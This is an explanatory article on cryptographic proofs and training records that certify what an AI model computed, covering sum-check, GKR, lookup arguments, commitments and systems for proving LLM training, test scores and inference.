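# Cryptographic proofs and training records as certificates of what an AI computed

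## What a proof of computation asserts

A proof of computation is a certificate that accompanies a program's output. It lets someone who does not trust the sender check that the output follows from the agreed program and inputs, with far less work than running the program again. Complexity theorists and cryptographers developed the basic methods for general computation in the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers later applied them to machine learning. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers research published between June 2017 and August 2025 and analyses 27 studies from it. A training record is a looser kind of certificate than a cryptographic proof. The developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training, and a checker re-runs selected stretches between them.

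People want such certificates because a trained model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the file how they were produced. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues point out in *ZKBoost* (2026) that a dishonest provider could build a model by hand, mix unauthorised data into the training set or skip part of the training. Its customers would have no way to tell. Customers who can only use a model over the internet also can't tell how its answers were produced. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) give the example of a provider that charges for one model and serves a cheaper one.

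### The agreed run and the two parties

A client pays a developer to train a language model. They agree on a recipe R (the training program and all its settings), a dataset D, starting weights W0 (the numbers the model begins with), and a random seed s, which the program uses to derive every random choice, such as the order of the training examples. After T steps, the developer delivers the final weights WT, and the client wants to know whether the agreed training run produced them.

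The agreement needs to include the seed s because training usually involves chance. Fixing s leaves only one correct result, whereas the same R, D and W0 could otherwise produce many different sets of weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rates training as substantially harder to prove than the use of a finished model, because a training run is long, carries its state from step to step and is often randomised.

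The developer, which did the computation and makes the claim, is called the *prover*. The client, which checks the claim with far less work, is called the *verifier*. The public claim is the *statement*, and the private data that make it true are the *witness*.

If the data and the weights are trade secrets, the statement cannot contain them, so the developer publishes *commitments* in their place. A commitment is a short value computed from the data and a secret random number. It must be hiding (it reveals nothing about the data) and binding (the developer cannot later open it to different data). For large datasets, developers commonly use a *Merkle root*. The developer cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block into a short fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one remains. To check one block against the root, the verifier needs only that block and the few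 hashes along its path to the root.

### The claim as a formula

Write Com(D; r) for the commitment to D made with the random number r, and let cD, c0 and cT be the three published commitments. The claim that the developer has to prove is then:

> There exist D, W0, WT and random numbers r1, r2, r3 such that
> Com(D; r1) = cD, Com(W0; r2) = c0, Com(WT; r3) = cT,
> and R(D, W0, s) = WT.

Melissaris and colleagues use a relation of this form for XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is closer to the example. Its public part includes digests of the starting weights, the final weights and the data. Its witness also includes the batches of training examples, the model's intermediate values and the internal state of the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights.

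A useful proof of this claim has four properties. *Completeness* means an honest developer can always convince the client. *Soundness* means a false claim passes only with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means the client learns nothing about D or the weights except that the claim is true. *Succinctness* means the proof is short and quick to check compared with the run itself. A proof system is called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) if its proofs are short, need no dialogue, and are sound against provers with limited computing power. As Lavin, Liu and colleagues note in *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), a SNARK need not be zero-knowledge; those that are zero-knowledge are called zkSNARKs.

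The word "knowledge" in that name fixes a weakness in the formula. A Merkle root may be 256 bits long while a dataset fills many disks, so an astronomical number of datasets share any given root. Some of them almost certainly lead R, by accident, to weights that match cT, so the claim that suitable data merely *exist* is close to empty. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference between existence and knowledge with a hash function that has 256-bit outputs. Two different 257-bit inputs must share an output, because there are more inputs than outputs, but knowing this doesn't provide such a pair. Practical systems therefore aim for *knowledge soundness*, which means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must actually possess the witness. Knowledge soundness and binding together fix the weakness, because the developer cannot feasibly find a second dataset for the same commitment.

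### What the equation leaves out

The formula specifies a relation between values and does not record how anyone obtained them. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) says explicitly that "executed correctly" means "that the given output is the correct one". *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) formalises the statement as a quadruple (M, x, y, t), meaning that the program M, on input x, gives y after exactly t steps. Even t depends only on M and x, so it would be the same if the prover had found y by a faster route.

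ZKBoost uses this freedom. Ordinary XGBoost grows its trees one after another, each from the root down, and a proof that followed this order would require a great deal of computation. Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees instead. Their procedure runs every data point through every tree, rebuilds the statistics at each node from the leaves up, and checks that each split was the best one available. The checks on different trees can run in parallel. The paper proves that the procedure accepts a model if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it, so the certificate is as strong as one that followed the original order.

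The equation still holds if the developer copied WT from someone else who had run R, or first trained fifty other models to choose R. It also holds if W0 already reflects training on forbidden data, because W0 is an input and the equation does not specify its origin. The equation does not establish what D contains, although a developer can attach further proofs about the committed data, for instance that certain protected works are absent. It also does not cover other programs on the same machines, so detecting such undeclared computation requires different tools.

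The choice of equation matters as much as the strength of the proof. Peng and colleagues divide the field into verifiable training, testing and inference, and the three certify quite different things:

| Type of claim | Equation | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | the model with weights W, given input x, outputs y | x, y, commitment to W | W |
| Testing | the model with weights W scores v on test data S | S, v, commitment to W | W |
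| Training | R(D, W0, s) = WT | R, s, commitments to D, W0 and WT | D, W0, WT |

The labels do not always follow this division. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a "proof of training" for language models, but its equation belongs in the testing row. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test sequences, then proves the score those weights reach on them. This order stops the trainer from fitting the model to the test. It also makes the computation required independent of the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* reports 131 seconds of proving and under half a second of checking for a model with 13 billion parameters, though these figures cover the main operations measured separately. In the running example, such a certificate would show that WT performs well on the client's questions, but it would be equally valid for weights produced without R or D.

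### Why checking a sample of steps is not enough

The client could simply re-run the training, but then there would be no point in paying the developer. A cheaper idea is to check some of the steps. If a fraction f of the steps is false and the client picks k steps at random, each pick misses with probability 1 − f, and the chance of catching at least one false step is

> 1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, this gives 95%. The figure does not depend on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for very long computations. But if only one step in a million is false, the same 300 checks find it with a probability of 0.03%, and to reach 95% the client would have to check about 950,000 steps of a million-step run. Walfish and Blumberg point out in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that auditing a small sample assumes any errors are fairly frequent. This is a bad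 assumption for training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so one false step can replace them all with weights from somewhere else.

The same difficulty arises in a simpler form in cloud storage. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues let a client audit a server by sampling random blocks of a stored file. This sampling would probably miss the loss of a single block. In *Robust Remote Data Checking*, Curtmola, Khan and Burns added error-correcting codes, which store the file with enough redundancy to restore missing pieces. If the code can repair the loss of 1% of the blocks, the server must lose more than 1% before any data become unrecoverable, and 300 samples will usually reveal a loss of that size.

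Proof systems use a similar remedy for computation. The prover records every intermediate value in a transcript and encodes it so that a single error changes almost all of the encoding. Polynomials do this well. If the transcript has a million numbers, exactly one polynomial of degree below a million takes those values at a million fixed points. Changing one number gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of such a degree can agree at no more than 999,999 points. If the verifier picks a point at random among 2^61 possibilities, the chance of hitting one where they agree is below one in a trillion. The verifier does not know the correct polynomial, so it needs a way to test the prover's answers without it, such as the sum-check protocol.

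### Where the idea came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. The verifier tosses coins to choose unpredictable questions for the prover, who then has only a small probability of getting a false statement accepted. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy described a setup in which "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, writes that in such a scheme checking must take significantly less time than computing, proving must not take vastly more time than computing, and false statements must have practically no chance of being accepted.

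A probabilistically checkable proof is an encoding so redundant that a verifier has a fixed chance of noticing a false statement after reading only three randomly chosen bits, and can repeat the test to raise that chance. The encoded string is longer than the computation, so sending it would defeat the purpose. The verifier cannot just ask for single bits either, because a dishonest prover would make up each answer to suit the question. To prevent this, Kilian in 1992 had the prover first commit to the string by sending its Merkle root. The verifier then names some positions, and the prover opens them against the root. Micali later removed the need for interaction by letting a hash function choose the positions, and concluded that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. Both methods assume a prover with limited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues, in work first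 presented in 2008 on what they called "delegating computation", gave a method that needs no commitments and is sound against provers of any computing power.

For a long time this work was only theoretical. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that the early constructions, implemented as written, would have needed thousands of years to produce and check a proof. They report that once researchers began to build real systems, trillionfold speedups over the naive versions were not uncommon.

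### Why GPU arithmetic is awkward to certify

The encodings work with exact numbers, usually the integers modulo a large prime p, which form a *finite field*, and adding them in any order gives the same result. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which developers train most large models, use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1, but (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. A matrix product consists of long sums, which a GPU splits among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines the parts can differ between chips and software versions.

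Melissaris and colleagues call floating-point arithmetic "doubly problematic" because it does not fit the finite field and leaves the verifier without a unique sequence of correct values to check against. In the running example, two honest runs of R with the same D, W0 and s may end in slightly different weights, so the equation R(D, W0, s) = WT has no definite truth value until someone specifies the order of every sum.

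The usual solution is *quantisation*, which replaces each number with an integer at a fixed scale. At a scale of 1,000, 0.125 becomes 125 and 0.25 becomes 250. Their product is 31,250 at a scale of one million, so the program must divide by 1,000 and round down to return to the original scale, which gives 31, or 0.031. Since a finite field has no rounding, the prover supplies the quotient 31 and the remainder 250, and the verifier checks that 31,250 = 31 × 1,000 + 250.

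Because the arithmetic is modulo p, a dishonest prover could offer the quotient 500 with the remainder p − 468,750, and the equation would still hold, so 0.125 times 0.25 would count as 0.5. The proof must therefore also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 999. Melissaris and colleagues found soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference. To stop a prover from exploiting numbers that wrap around p, they added such range checks and protected versions of comparison, division and truncation. They consider the weakness common to proof systems for machine learning.

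Quantisation can reduce accuracy only slightly. The fixed-point version of XGBoost in ZKBoost stayed within 1% of the ordinary version on every dataset tested, although decision trees are far simpler than language models. Quantisation has a larger effect on the claim being proved, because R must now be the fixed-point program and the developer must have trained with it, or at least deliver the weights it produces. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead states its soundness "under quantization/approximation tolerances", which allows any run whose deviations stay within the permitted margin. Liang and colleagues prove their scores on an integer copy of the finished weights. This works for a test score, but if a developer trains in floating point and rounds WT afterwards, the rounded weights cannot be expected to satisfy the training equation.

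## Proving one matrix multiplication

Once every number is an integer modulo p, most of the computation in a recipe like R is matrix multiplication. A neural network layer multiplies a matrix of activations (the intermediate values that represent the text or image) by a matrix of weights. Each entry of the result is found by multiplying the entries of a row by the matching entries of a column and adding the products. For two n × n matrices, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, about 69 billion for n = 4,096. A verifier can check the result in close to n² operations, where n² is the number of entries in each matrix, about 17 million in this example.

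Take p = 97. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The developer sends C, and the client wants to check that C = AB.

### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product C = AB without multiplying A by B. The client picks a random vector x and compares Cx with A(Bx), which are equal if the product is correct. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² multiplications of numbers, which is 50 million for n = 4,096.

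*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) uses the vector x = (1, r, r², ..., r^(n−1)) for a single random r. Each entry of Cx is a polynomial in r whose coefficients are one row of C. The polynomial for a wrong row can agree with the correct one at no more than n − 1 values of r, so a false C passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. With r = 10 in the example, Bx = (65, 87), and both A(Bx) and Cx equal (239, 543). If the developer had sent 51 instead of 50, the second entry of Cx would be 553 and the client would reject.

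The developer must not know r before it sends C. If it knew that r would be 10, it could send (33, 51) as the second row, because 33 + 10 × 51 is also 543.

For a single product, this check is hard to improve on, since the developer does no extra work. But the client needs A, B and C in full. A network multiplies many matrices in sequence, so the client would have to receive every intermediate matrix even though it needs only the last result. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives the example of finding a graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, by repeatedly squaring a matrix. For a graph with a million nodes, sending even one of these matrices takes 10^12 words of data, which is terabytes. The paper's protocol for the same problem sends kilobytes. It also relies on random evaluation, but it first turns each matrix into a polynomial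 in several variables.

### From a matrix to a polynomial

Number the rows and columns from 0 and write the numbers in binary. A 2 × 2 matrix is then a function of two bits, with A(0,0) = 1, A(0,1) = 2, A(1,0) = 3 and A(1,1) = 4. The *multilinear extension* of A is the polynomial that takes these four values and has degree at most one in each variable. Exactly one such polynomial exists, and a simple recipe produces it:

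> A(x,y) = 1·(1−x)(1−y) + 2·(1−x)y + 3·x(1−y) + 4·xy = 1 + 2x + y

Each of the four products equals 1 at its own pair of bits and 0 at the other three pairs. The same method gives B(x,y) = 5 + 2x + y and C(x,y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. These polynomials can be evaluated at any x and y, so A(3,5) is defined even though the matrix A has no row 3 or column 5. An n × n matrix needs log n bits for the row and log n for the column (logarithms here are base 2), so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix becomes a polynomial in 24 variables.

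By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials in several variables also agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points, where d is their total degree. So if the developer sends a false C, its extension agrees with that of the true C at a random point with probability at most (2 log n)/p.

Matrix multiplication carries over to the extensions:

> C(x,y) = A(x,0)·B(0,y) + A(x,1)·B(1,y)

When x and y are bits, the equation is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides have degree at most one in x and in y, and only one such polynomial takes the given values on bits, so the equation holds for all x and y. For larger matrices, the right-hand side has n terms, one for each string b of log n bits.

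The client now picks the random point (3,5). From the matrix it received, it computes C(3,5) = 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166, which is 69 modulo 97. The input matrices give A(3,0) = 7, A(3,1) = 8, B(0,5) = 10 and B(1,5) = 12, and 7·10 + 8·12 = 70 + 96 = 166. Fixing the point combines the rows of A into the single row (7, 8) and the columns of B into the single column (10, 12), which reduces the claim about the whole matrix product to a claim about one sum.

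A client that holds A and B could compute this sum itself, which would be little more than a variant of Freivalds' check. The sum-check protocol is useful when the client does not hold A and B.

### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol* for claims of the form "this polynomial, summed over all inputs made of bits, gives H". In the example, the developer replaces the bit b with a variable t and obtains

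> g(t) = A(3,t)·B(t,5) = (7 + t)(10 + 2t) = 70 + 24t + 2t²

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The developer sends the coefficients 70, 24 and 2.
2. The client checks that the degree is at most 2 and that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, the value it computed from C.
3. The client picks a random t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 70 + 96 + 32 = 198.
4. The client checks this against A(3,4)·B(4,5) = 11·18 = 198.

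For the last step, the client needs one value of A's extension and one value of B's. It does not need the matrices if it can get those two values in another trustworthy way.

Suppose the developer sends 51 in place of 50. The extension of the false matrix is C(x,y) + xy, so its value at (3,5) is 166 + 15 = 181. For the true g, g(0) + g(1) is still 166, so the client rejects immediately if the developer sends g. The developer must instead send a different polynomial h with h(0) + h(1) = 181 and hope that h and g agree at the client's t. Because h − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, h and g can agree at no more than two of the 97 possible values of t.

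The developer can choose the two points where the false polynomial agrees with g. For example, h(t) = 57 + 51t + 16t² has the required sum, 57 + 124 = 181, and agrees with g modulo 97 at t = 2 and t = 3. If the client picks 2 or 3, the false product passes. At t = 4, h gives 517, which is 32 modulo 97, while 11·18 is 4 modulo 97, so the client rejects. The false polynomial passes with probability 2/97, or about 2%. The false product can also pass if the random point (x,y) chosen earlier has x = 0 or y = 0, where the true and false extensions agree, which adds at most another 2/97.

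With larger matrices the protocol takes one round for each bit of b. In each round the prover leaves one bit as a variable, sums over all the later bits and sends the resulting polynomial. The verifier replaces the variable with a random number, which leaves a sum with one variable fewer. Thaler's book works through the polynomial 2x³ + xz + yz, whose values at the eight possible inputs of three bits add up to 12:

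| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random choice | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | x = 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + y | 34 + 35 = 69 | y = 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5z | 16 + 21 = 37 | z = 6 | 46 |

The verifier finishes by evaluating the original polynomial at (2, 3, 6), which gives 16 + 12 + 18 = 46. It has evaluated the polynomial once instead of eight times. With 30 variables, one evaluation would replace about a billion.

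A false claim leads to another false claim in the next round unless the prover is lucky. For v variables of degree at most d, the probability that the prover is lucky in any round is at most vd/p. For a matrix product, v = log n and d = 2. Including the choice of the first point, the total chance of error is at most (4 log n)/p. For n = 4,096, this bound is 48/p. Modulo 97 it would be 49%, which is too high to be useful. Modulo 2^61 − 1, the prime used in Thaler's 2013 experiments, it is about 2 in 10^17. For a million such products, the total chance of error is at most about 2 in 10^11.

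Thaler writes that practical systems often use even larger fields, with between 2^128 and 2^256 elements. Most systems derive the random choices by hashing the prover's own messages (the Fiat–Shamir transform). As the blog Cryptography Engineering explains, a dishonest prover can then try many first messages, looking for one whose hash lets a false claim pass. A larger field makes such a message harder to find.

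### What the proof costs

The prover in Thaler's protocol can compute the product with any algorithm, and proving the result then takes only on the order of n² more operations. The prover keeps a table of each matrix's values. Each time a variable is fixed at r, it merges the entries in pairs, replacing each pair with (1 − r) times the first plus r times the second. This halves the table in every round, so the total work, n² + n²/2 + n²/4 and so on, stays below 2n² steps for each matrix. In the example, this merging turned the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (7, 8).

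The verifier's work is also of order n², almost all of it spent on evaluating the extensions. The messages in the protocol amount to only about 3 log n numbers from the prover, in addition to C itself. Thaler measured the following times on a sequential implementation:

| Matrix size | Product in ordinary integers | Product in the finite field | Extra time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
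| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2.17 s | 9.11 s | 0.03 s | 0.67 s |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 18.23 s | 73.65 s | 0.13 s | 2.89 s |

At the larger size, the proof added less than 1% to the time needed to multiply the matrices. Finite-field arithmetic added much more, making the multiplication itself four times slower. A prover can avoid some of this slowdown by multiplying ordinary integers and reducing the results modulo p afterwards, provided the numbers are small enough not to overflow. The verifier took about a sixth of the time it would have needed to multiply the matrices itself, and this saving grows with n. But Thaler compared his protocol with the schoolbook method on a conventional processor. A modern GPU multiplies matrices so much faster that the additional field arithmetic would make up a larger share of the total time.

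### From one product to a whole network

Suppose the developer multiplies C by another matrix E and sends only the final result. The client picks a random point in that result, and a sum-check leaves the client with two claims, one about a value of E's extension and one about a value of C's extension, such as C(3,5) = 69. The developer doesn't have to send C for the client to check the second claim, because C is the product of A and B, and a second sum-check replaces the claim about C with one about A and one about B.

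Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum use this kind of reduction for general computations, in the method now known as GKR after their initials. The prover and verifier first write the computation as a layered circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers from the layer below. Let V_i(z) be the extension of the function that gives the output of gate z in layer i, with layer 1 as the output layer. Then

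> V_i(z) = Σ over x, y of { add_i(z,x,y)·(V_{i+1}(x) + V_{i+1}(y)) + mult_i(z,x,y)·V_{i+1}(x)·V_{i+1}(y) }

The sum runs over all pairs of gates in layer i+1. The function add_i(z,x,y) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates x and y, and 0 otherwise, while mult_i does the same for multiplication. The verifier starts from a claim about V_1 at a random point. A sum-check on the formula reduces this to claims about V_2 at two random points. To merge them, the prover sends the polynomial for V_2 restricted to the line through both points, and the verifier picks a random point on that line. This leaves a single claim about layer 2, and the verifier can repeat the procedure for layer 3. The final claim is only about the inputs, so the verifier can check it directly.

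A naive prover takes time at least proportional to S³, where S is the number of gates in the circuit. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, and Thaler later reduced it to a constant multiple of S for circuits with a regular wiring pattern. In his experiments, the new prover was at least 200 times faster than the earlier one and less than 10 times slower than a program that only evaluated the circuit.

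The wiring also affects the verifier's work, because the verifier must evaluate add_i and mult_i at random points. If the wiring is irregular, the verifier first has to go through the whole circuit, which takes as much work as running it. Thaler showed that when the same circuit processes many separate inputs, the verifier needs to do this for only one copy. This suits neural networks, which apply the same operations to many inputs at once.

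The residual connections in a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, present another difficulty. They add a block's input to its output, so some values skip the layers in between. Zhang, Liu and colleagues extended GKR to circuits with arbitrary connections while keeping the prover's work proportional to the size of the circuit.

General GKR is a poor way to prove a large matrix product, because the circuit for the schoolbook method has about n³ gates and the prover may have to store the value of each one. Thaler expected provers to run out of memory long before they ran out of time. A practical system therefore treats the whole product as one special layer. *Matrix Multiplication Layer*, part of the documentation for a GKR prover from the digital-identity project Worldcoin, describes such a layer. It uses a single sum-check, which leaves one claim about each matrix.

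GKR appeals for machine learning mainly because the prover does not have to commit to values that follow from others by addition and multiplication. Many other proof systems require a commitment to every intermediate value, and Worldcoin's *GKR Background* identifies these commitments as the usual bottleneck. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* reports an estimate by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that GKR can reduce the overhead of proving a computation from about 100 times the original work to less than 15 times. The post gives no measurements to support this estimate, and Shahabi works for a company that builds such provers.

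### Softmax and activation functions

Some steps in a network are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. Softmax is one example, because it uses the exponential function, which is not a polynomial. It replaces each score x in a row with e^x and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Even ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is difficult, because numbers modulo p have no natural sign.

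A *lookup argument* avoids computing the function inside the proof. The two parties agree on a public table of every permitted input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. For ReLU on whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table has five rows, (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the network applies ReLU to −1, 2 and 2. The prover commits to the pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 2), and to how many times it used each row (0, 1, 0, 0 and 2). The verifier then picks a random number α and turns every pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy.

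One common method compares two sums of fractions. Write u for the numbers that come from the prover's pairs, t for those that come from the table, and m for the number of times the prover used each row. The prover shows that

> Σ 1/(X − u) = Σ m/(X − t)

at a random X. If every pair comes from the table, the two sides are equal. If the prover slips in the false pair (−1, 1), the left side contains the fraction 1/(X + 1 − α). Unless α happens to make this pair coincide with a table row, nothing on the right can cancel it, and the two sides differ at nearly every X. The prover can add fractions by keeping track of numerators and denominators separately, which takes only additions and multiplications. GKR can therefore check the sums, and LambdaClass' *Interactive Proof Implementation in Rust* reports that developers now use it to make lookup arguments faster, including those in zkVMs, virtual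 machines that prove their own execution.

Lookups also provide the range checks that quantisation requires. To show that a remainder lies between 0 and 999, the prover looks it up in a table of those 1,000 numbers.

The size of the table limits the method. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows, but a 32-bit input would need more than four billion. For the exponential, the prover can split the input into two 16-bit parts, look up each one and multiply the results, because e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. The table entries are rounded, so the proof certifies a rounded version of softmax, and the agreed program has to use the same one. To certify test scores, Liang and colleagues combine lookups with ordinary polynomial equations for softmax, activation functions and normalisation, which requires an inverse square root. Their auditor recomputes the public tables, so the prover cannot substitute a false one.

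Looked-up values are not computed from earlier ones by addition and multiplication, so the prover has to supply them as part of its witness and commit to them. GKR therefore saves commitments on the matrix products but saves less wherever a network uses softmax or an activation function.

### Private weights

At the end of the sum-check, the client needed A(3,4) = 11 and B(4,5) = 18. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* describes two ways to get such values. The verifier can evaluate the polynomial directly, or the prover can supply the value through a *polynomial commitment*. If B holds the developer's secret weights, the client can use only the second method for B.

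With a polynomial commitment, the prover publishes a short value that fixes the whole polynomial. Later the verifier names a point, and the prover returns the polynomial's value there, along with a proof that the value matches the commitment. A Merkle root would not do this efficiently. It opens individual entries, but B(4,5) depends on all of them:

> B(4,5) = 12·5 − 15·6 − 16·7 + 20·8 = 18

The developer would have to reveal the entire matrix to justify a single number.

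Worldcoin's prover uses Hyrax, according to Worldcoin's *Quickstart*. Hyrax takes advantage of the structure of this sum by having the developer commit to each row of B separately. Anyone can add these commitments together or multiply them by known numbers to get a commitment to the same combination of rows. To evaluate B at (4,5), the client combines the two row commitments with the factors 1 − 4 = −3 and 4, which gives a commitment to −3·(5, 6) + 4·(7, 8) = (13, 14). In the simplest version, the developer reveals (13, 14), and the client checks it against the combined commitment and then computes −4·13 + 5·14 = 18. For an n × n matrix, the developer sends n row commitments and one row of n numbers, instead of n² numbers.

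In this simple version, the client still learns something about the weights from the combined row. The sum-check also leaks information, since the coefficients 70, 24 and 2 depend on the entries of both matrices. Thaler describes two remedies. The prover can send commitments to its messages instead of the messages themselves, and prove in zero knowledge that the hidden messages would pass the verifier's checks. Or it can commit to a random polynomial beforehand, add a random multiple of it to the original polynomial, and run the sum-check on the total, so that the random values mask the real ones.

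Adding commitments also weakens sum-check's guarantee, because a prover powerful enough to break a commitment could open it to any value.

The protocol of Liang and colleagues works backward from a Transformer's last layer to its first. At each layer, it reduces a claim about the layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights. The auditor checks the weight claims against the trainer's commitment and directly evaluates the remaining claims about the test sequences. The trainer commits to the weights once per model and can reuse that commitment in every later audit, but it must commit to the activations again each time.

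## Proving the output of a language model

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the whole network, scores every entry in its vocabulary and picks one. It then processes that token and everything before it to produce the next. A proof of the answer has to cover the network's calculations and the choice of every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves complete answers from two models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Six of the paper's ten authors work for the company Lagrange Labs.

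### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a client sends GPT-2 the prompt "The sky is" and the model answers "blue and clear", with one token per word.

1. The provider converts the model's weights to integers and publishes a commitment to them. It does this once per model.
2. It runs the integer model on the prompt and generates the answer in the usual way, without proving anything yet.
3. It proves that each layer's output follows from the layer's input and the committed weights, using sum-check and lookup tables. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 Transformer blocks.
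4. It proves that each token of the answer had the highest score among the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary.
5. The client checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) uses DeepProve to prove GPT-2's answers. DeepProve's polynomial commitments need a setup phase, which in this paper covered a prompt and answer of at most 64 tokens in total. The provider can reuse the result of the setup for any number of proofs.

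### Proving the finished answer

The provider could include the generation itself in the proof. The model would process three tokens to produce "blue", four to produce "and" and five to produce "clear", or twelve token positions in total. This total grows with the square of the sequence length and reaches about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens. Ordinary servers avoid reprocessing earlier tokens by storing their intermediate values and reading them back. But a proof of that process must also show that every value read back is the one the server stored, which Gailly and colleagues consider computationally demanding too.

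DeepProve certifies the finished sequence instead. The provider already has the whole answer when it starts proving, so it can run the model once over "The sky is blue and". A Transformer of this kind has a *causal mask*, which stops each token from drawing on later ones, so the scores after "is" are the same as when the model had read only "The sky is". A single pass gives the scores after "is", "blue" and "and", and the proof shows that "blue", "and" and "clear" had the highest scores at those positions.

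If the provider had changed "blue" to "green", "blue" would still have the highest score after "is", and the check would fail there. If all three checks pass, step-by-step generation would have given the same answer, because the prompt determines the first token, the prompt and the first token determine the second, and so on.

Many services choose each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, rather than always picking the highest-scoring one. The proof then needs a fixed source of randomness, just as the training recipe needed the seed s. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the random choices from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the client, so the provider cannot try several seeds and keep the answer it prefers.

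Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with no significant loss in accuracy. They say this is 20 to 60 times the speed of earlier systems. Splitting the proving across several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

An outside measurement on stated hardware was much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve on 32 CPU threads with 16-bit weights and activations. Proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, or about nine tokens a minute, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. Part of the gap is due to the short text, since proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. A linear extrapolation gives roughly two seconds for each additional token, or fewer than 30 tokens a minute. The rate of 174 tokens a minute presumably also reflects faster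 hardware or a different version of the software.

### From single tokens to whole transcripts

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM in 2024. It uses sum-check for matrix products, a lookup argument for other functions, and a special protocol for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. It handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.36 seconds to check.

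*DiFR* repeats an estimate, extrapolated from these figures, that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. This assumes a separate pass and new commitments for every token. But according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), zkLLM's roughly 15 minutes already covers an input of 2,048 tokens. Proving the finished sequence would need only one such pass, so nearly all of the estimated time comes from proving the tokens one by one.

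Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved a GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds, 279 and 185 times faster than two systems from the year before. The proofs are about 101 kilobytes. Peng and colleagues note that zkGPT does not yet address long answers. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to certain components, such as softmax.

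In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use the causal mask to prove the whole record of an AI agent's work in one pass. An agent is a language model that calls outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A dishonest provider could invent a tool's reply and so steer everything the agent does next. zkAgent attaches a further proof to each reply, showing either that the reply came over an authenticated web connection or that a particular program produced it.

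zkAgent derives its quantisation scales from the weights alone, so later tokens can't change how the model rounds the values for earlier ones. If the scales depended on the largest value anywhere in the text, a later token could change that rounding, and the single pass might not reproduce the original answer.

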